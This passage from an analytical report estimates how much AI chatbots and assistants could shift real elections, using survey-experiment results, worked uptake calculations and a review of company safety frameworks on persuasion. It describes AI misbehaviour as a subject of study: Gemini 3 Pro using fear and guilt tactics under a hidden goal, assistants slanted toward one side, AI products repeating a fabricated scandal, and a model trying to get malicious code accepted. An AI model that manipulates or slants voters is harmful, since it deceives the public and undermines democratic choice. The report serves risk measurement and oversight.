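A campaign could learn much more by randomly assigning people only after they respond, as in the Miami canvassers' design. If Defend Our Courts had left a random half of its 1.1 million voters without texts, the trial could have detected a difference between the halves as small as about 0.27 percentage points. But only 0.9% of people replied. Assuming the texts did nothing to those who ignored them, support among those who replied would have had to rise by about 29 points to produce that difference.

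If the group had texted everyone and randomly assigned the 10,000 who replied to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot, with 5,000 people per chatbot, it could have detected an effect as small as 2.8 points. The software could assign people automatically, since the AI takes over when someone replies. A campaign that didn't want to give up half of its persuasive conversations could assign only a fifth of people to the neutral chatbot and still detect an effect of 3.5 points.

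Turnout would be the easiest outcome to measure. US voter records are generally available to campaigns and show who voted, though not for whom, so researchers could check turnout for nearly everyone without a survey. To learn whom people voted for, they would need a survey, ideally run by an organisation with no visible link to the campaign. If a fifth of people answered, the smallest detectable effect would rise from 2.8 points to about 6.3, and different response rates in the two groups could bias the result.

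The campaign should register the trial, which means publishing the planned comparison and outcome before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a vendor could run many trials and advertise the best one. If 50 campaigns each tested a chatbot that had no effect, there would be about a 72% chance of at least one trial showing a statistically significant gain. The same campaigns could detect a change in turnout of about 0.4 points if they agreed in advance to pool their results and each had 10,000 replies.

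The maker of an assistant could study many more people without having to recruit them. It could ask users for permission, then randomly give some of them the assistant's normal answers about candidates and others only links to official and nonpartisan guides. A survey after the election would show whether the normal answers had shifted votes, including through an unintended political lean. With 39,000 survey responses in each group, the trial could detect a shift of 1 percentage point among people who ask about elections. Some users who received only links would probably ask another chatbot, which would make the measured effect too small.

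The company should not test a deliberate partisan slant this way, because that could change the result of a real election. It could test one on volunteers, using a policy question, as Kalla did. A trial of ordinary answers raises fewer objections, and it would measure the effect of the answers voters get when they ask an assistant how to vote.

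## Estimating a real-world effect from a survey effect

Until a campaign or an AI company publishes a trial of that kind, anyone who needs a figure has to start from a survey effect and make assumptions about what the survey didn't measure. The result should be a range, with each input labeled as measured or guessed.

### The steps in order

1. Choose the outcome and the population. "Yes votes on a ballot measure, among everyone who votes" is specific enough, but "influence on the election" isn't. Field experiments on campaign contact put the effect near zero in general elections between candidates, so a survey result about a policy is a poor starting point for forecasting one.
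2. Use the effect that remains near the date of the vote, not the immediate one. If the study had no follow-up, assume that 25% to 45% of the effect lasts a month.
3. Multiply by uptake, counting people and not messages.
4. Multiply by a range for the share of the effect that carries over from a survey to an ordinary conversation. This discount should cover only people who have the conversation, because step 3 has already removed everyone else.
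5. Reduce the result for opposition only if rivals are likely to respond more strongly than they did during the study's follow-up. Ordinary campaigning is already part of the fading.
6. List what could make the result too low. Steps 2 to 5 all shrink the number, so a cautious person who picks a low value each time will end up with almost nothing.

Both examples below concern a state ballot measure, with the conversations held about a month before the vote. Policy surveys are more like ballot measures than candidate elections, since no party label appears next to the choice.

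### A campaign's chatbot

Suppose the campaign for the measure invites a million voters to chat with its AI. The last column shows how many supporters the campaign would gain if one input took its low or high value and the others stayed at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting effect on people who chat | 2 points (assumed) | 5 points (measured) | 9 points (assumed) | 72 to 324 |
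| Uptake | 0.4% (measured) | 0.9% (measured) | 5% (a vendor's figure) | 80 to 1,000 |
| Share that carries over from the survey | 14% (guessed, for video ads) | 50% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 50 to 360 |
| Share left after extra opposition | 50% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 113 to 225 |

The middle inputs give 0.018 percentage points, or 180 supporters per million voters invited:

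5 × 0.009 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.018

Chen and colleagues found the 5-point effect five weeks after a conversation about college tuition. The low value is what would remain of their smallest immediate effect, 6 points on restroom use, if a third of it lasted. The high value is what would remain of their largest, 20.3 points, if 45% of it lasted.

If every input is at its low value, the campaign gains about 6 supporters, and if every input is at its high value, it gains 4,500. Neither is likely, because the inputs would all have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a better upper limit comes from multiplying the middle estimate by

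**exp(√Σ(ln r)²)**

where *r* is the ratio of each input's high value to its middle value. The ratios here are 1.8, 5.6, 2 and 1.25, which combine to a factor of about 7. Dividing by the matching factor for the low values, about 6, gives the lower limit. The range is then roughly 30 to 1,300 supporters per million, or 0.003 to 0.13 points. The errors may not be fully independent, since an offer that attracts more people also attracts different people.

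The estimate depends most on uptake. The 5% figure is the lower end of what one texting company says it achieves, and it probably includes people who replied only to say "stop". A campaign could measure uptake cheaply by inviting a few thousand voters and counting how many write more than once.

The share of the survey effect that carries over matters almost as much and is harder to measure. It is probably below 100%, partly because voters usually know that a campaign's chatbot is meant to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people about the persuasive aim reduced the effect on every issue tested.

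### A slanted assistant

The other example is a general-purpose assistant whose answers lean toward one side of the measure, either by design or because of a flaw in training. If 20% of voters ask it about the measure and the lasting effect on them is 5 percentage points, support across the electorate moves by 1 point (0.20 × 5). With a discount factor of 14%, it moves by 0.14 points.

The 14% is the experts' median guess for video ads. The figure for chats could be higher because chat users are paying attention, or lower because the survey chatbots were trying to win an argument, while a slanted assistant may only be selective about which facts it presents.

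| Input | Low | Middle | High | Supporters gained per million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask assistants about the election | 3% (measured) | 8% (measured) | 20% (assumed) | 210 to 1,400 |
| Lasting effect of an openly persuasive chat | 2 points (assumed) | 5 points (measured) | 9 points (assumed) | 224 to 1,008 |
| Share that carries over to a slanted answer | 5% (from Kalla's experiment) | 14% (guessed, for video ads) | 100% (assumed) | 200 to 4,000 |
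| Share left after opposition | 50% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 280 to 560 |

The middle inputs give an effect of 0.056 points, or 560 supporters per million voters. Combining the errors as before gives a range of about 90 to 5,300 supporters per million, or 0.01 to 0.5 points. The 3% are people who wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to decide their vote. The middle value for opposition is 100% because rivals can't rebut a slant they haven't noticed. The low value allows for another popular assistant that leans the other way.

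All three usage figures cover all assistants combined. If only one company's assistant is slanted and it has a third of the users, the gain is about a third as large.

The share of the survey effect that carries over to real settings changes this estimate the most, since its low and high values differ by a factor of 20. A field experiment on how slanted answers affect the people who ask would therefore improve the estimate more than better polling on how many people consult assistants.

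The eight-week experiment by Kalla provides a partial check. Its result of 1 percentage point is an average over everyone who was given the slanted chatbot, including people who may never have mentioned the policy. The matching figure for uptake is therefore the share of adults who use chatbots for anything, which is about half of Americans according to a Pew survey cited by McQue. Kalla's chatbot also argued against each person's own view, whereas a slant in one direction can win over only those who start on the other side. If that is half the electorate, the effect is 0.25 points:

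0.50 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.25

That is more than four times the middle estimate but inside the range. This figure isn't precise enough to replace the range because, without adjustment for earlier opinions, Kalla's 1-point estimate could be off by 3 or 4 points either way. It also holds only if all assistants lean the same way and people use them as much as the participants used theirs.

### What could make these estimates too low

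The table leaves out three possibilities. A campaign could run early tests to find the groups that respond best and invite only them. It could also write again to people who have already chatted, and it might get supporters to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home.

The estimate for assistants leaves out people who read an AI summary above their search results without opening a chatbot. It also assumes that the slant works through arguments about policy, but a false story might do more damage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct, and AI products from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. The video appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began. None of the survey effects in the tables measures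 how a fabricated scandal affects a candidate when it comes from a source that voters trust.

People might also pass on what an AI has persuaded them of, which would raise both estimates. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), a later version of their paper on conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after the conversation. The conversation had a large effect on the posts when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, but little effect when it argued for one, even though participants' beliefs had changed. Second-hand influence may therefore be weaker when the AI is misleading people.

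The estimates could be too high for some models. In the same experiments, telling a model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But a selective answer about a ballot measure can be entirely accurate, so these safeguards would do less to prevent a political slant.

### Survey effects as an early warning

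Researchers can use a survey experiment to test a new model within weeks of its release and to compare a dozen models on the same issues. A field experiment takes months, requires people's consent or a good reason to do without it, and usually covers one model that will soon be out of date. Researchers could therefore run the same survey test on every major model and repeat a field experiment every year or two to update their estimate of the share of the survey effect that carries over.

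Survey results show a trend over time only if the test stays the same. Prompts, issues and panels all affect the result, so each round should reuse them and include one older model. If that model seems 20% more persuasive than it did in the last round, the difference comes from a change in the participants rather than the technology.

If nothing else changes, a 30% rise in the survey effect raises both estimates by 30%. But when half the participants support a policy at the start, a chatbot can raise support by at most 50 percentage points, so one that already raises it by 20 can become at most two and a half times as persuasive. Uptake of 0.9% could still, in principle, grow a hundredfold. A very large increase in risk would therefore have to come mostly from more people talking to persuasive AI or from effects that last longer. A survey test with forced exposure and no follow-up can't detect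 either change.

Waiting for visible effects would also give poor warning of AI persuasion. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies has not turned into persuasion in the real world, since campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to the technology and nobody can point to results. The lack of visible results is consistent with the middle estimates above, but also with effects several times larger, because nobody would notice 560 votes in a million, or even 2,500, by looking at vote totals. Simon (2026) makes a more cautious claim in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the tests suggest.

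When an estimate is meant as a warning, the top of its range is more useful than the middle. The assistant's upper limit is about 0.5 points, which could decide a close vote, while the campaign chatbot's is about 0.13. Researchers should therefore study the assistant first in the field.

### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google and OpenAI handle persuasion in nearly opposite ways.

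Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the current version (Google, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

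Google's published evidence comes from nine experiments with human participants by Akbulut and colleagues. These are a better basis than automated scoring because they measure what people do as well as what they think. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Counting these tactics isn't enough, because using them more often was not consistently associated with persuading more people. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to the effect in another.

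But participants had to exchange at least five messages with the model and gave their final answers immediately afterwards, so the studies don't measure uptake or persistence. Akbulut and colleagues also report odds ratios, which can't be used directly in an estimate because the gain in percentage points depends on how many people in the comparison group change sides. If 10% do, an odds ratio of 2 means that 18% change sides after talking to the AI, a gain of 8 points. If 40% do, the same ratio means that 57% change sides, a gain of 17 points. These gains would be in addition to the effect of the one-sided cards.

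Google considers a model's reach, or "the scope of the deployment", once the model has hit a critical level and the company is deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model below that level counts as acceptable without this step, so a moderately persuasive assistant with a billion users could pass, although it might influence far more people than a highly persuasive model with few users. The condition about severe harm in the definition could bring reach in earlier, but Google doesn't say how to measure it.

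Until April 2025, OpenAI rated its models on persuasion before release, and its recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI that swung an election would meet that definition only if the result led to such harm.

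In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It returned to manipulation in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules. That document lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks and includes election interference in the definition. OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the other three risks are, but says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage, and it prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing beforehand.

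OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring, because it shows what people do with a model outside a survey. However, monitoring starts only after the model is public, and investigators looking for covert influence operations may not notice that an assistant's ordinary answers lean to one side, the scenario with the higher estimate above. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion could also change again, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is revising its main framework after problems with hacking ability.

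The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has produced much of the survey evidence. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes two years of work, with dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants, and a test in which a model tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Persuading one person in the right job can be dangerous without a mass audience, so the estimates in this section don't apply to that risk.

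When the AI Security Institute published a report on trends in AI abilities, the UK government said the results came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risk (UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). In 2025, the institute ran a large study of how people use AI to look for political information, which comes closer to measuring reach than either company's framework does.

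Some safety tests use a model in place of human participants. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models tried to change the opinion of a voter played by OpenAI's o4-mini, and nearly all succeeded more than half the time. Such a test is cheap enough to run every week. But models are poor at predicting which arguments change people's minds, so a rise in this score is a reason to run an experiment with people before treating it as a warning.

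Neither company requires an estimate of how many people will have political conversations with a model before it releases one.

### What to track beside survey effects

Uptake is the easiest missing figure to get. Companies that run campaign chatbots already know how many people they contacted and how many wrote back more than once, and they could publish both numbers after each election. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat, but warned that this could change if it became easier to get people to talk to them. A rise in uptake from 1% to 5% would be the clearest sign that it had become easier, and would raise the estimated effect of a campaign more than any plausible improvement in the model.

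Pollsters could ask the same question about the use of AI assistants before every major election, so that a change in the answers reflects a change in use and not in wording. They should ask which assistant people used, because a slant in one affects only its own users. They should also separate people who look up a polling place from those who want advice on how to vote. Developers could provide better figures by publishing the share of their users who ask for voting advice, which they could do without revealing what anyone said.

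Measuring persistence requires only follow-up surveys. Researchers testing a new model could contact participants again after a week and a month, and report how much of the difference between the randomly assigned groups remained. If a new model had the same immediate effect as its predecessor but twice as much of it remained after a month, the estimated effect on a vote a month away would double, but a company that tested only immediate effects would report no change.
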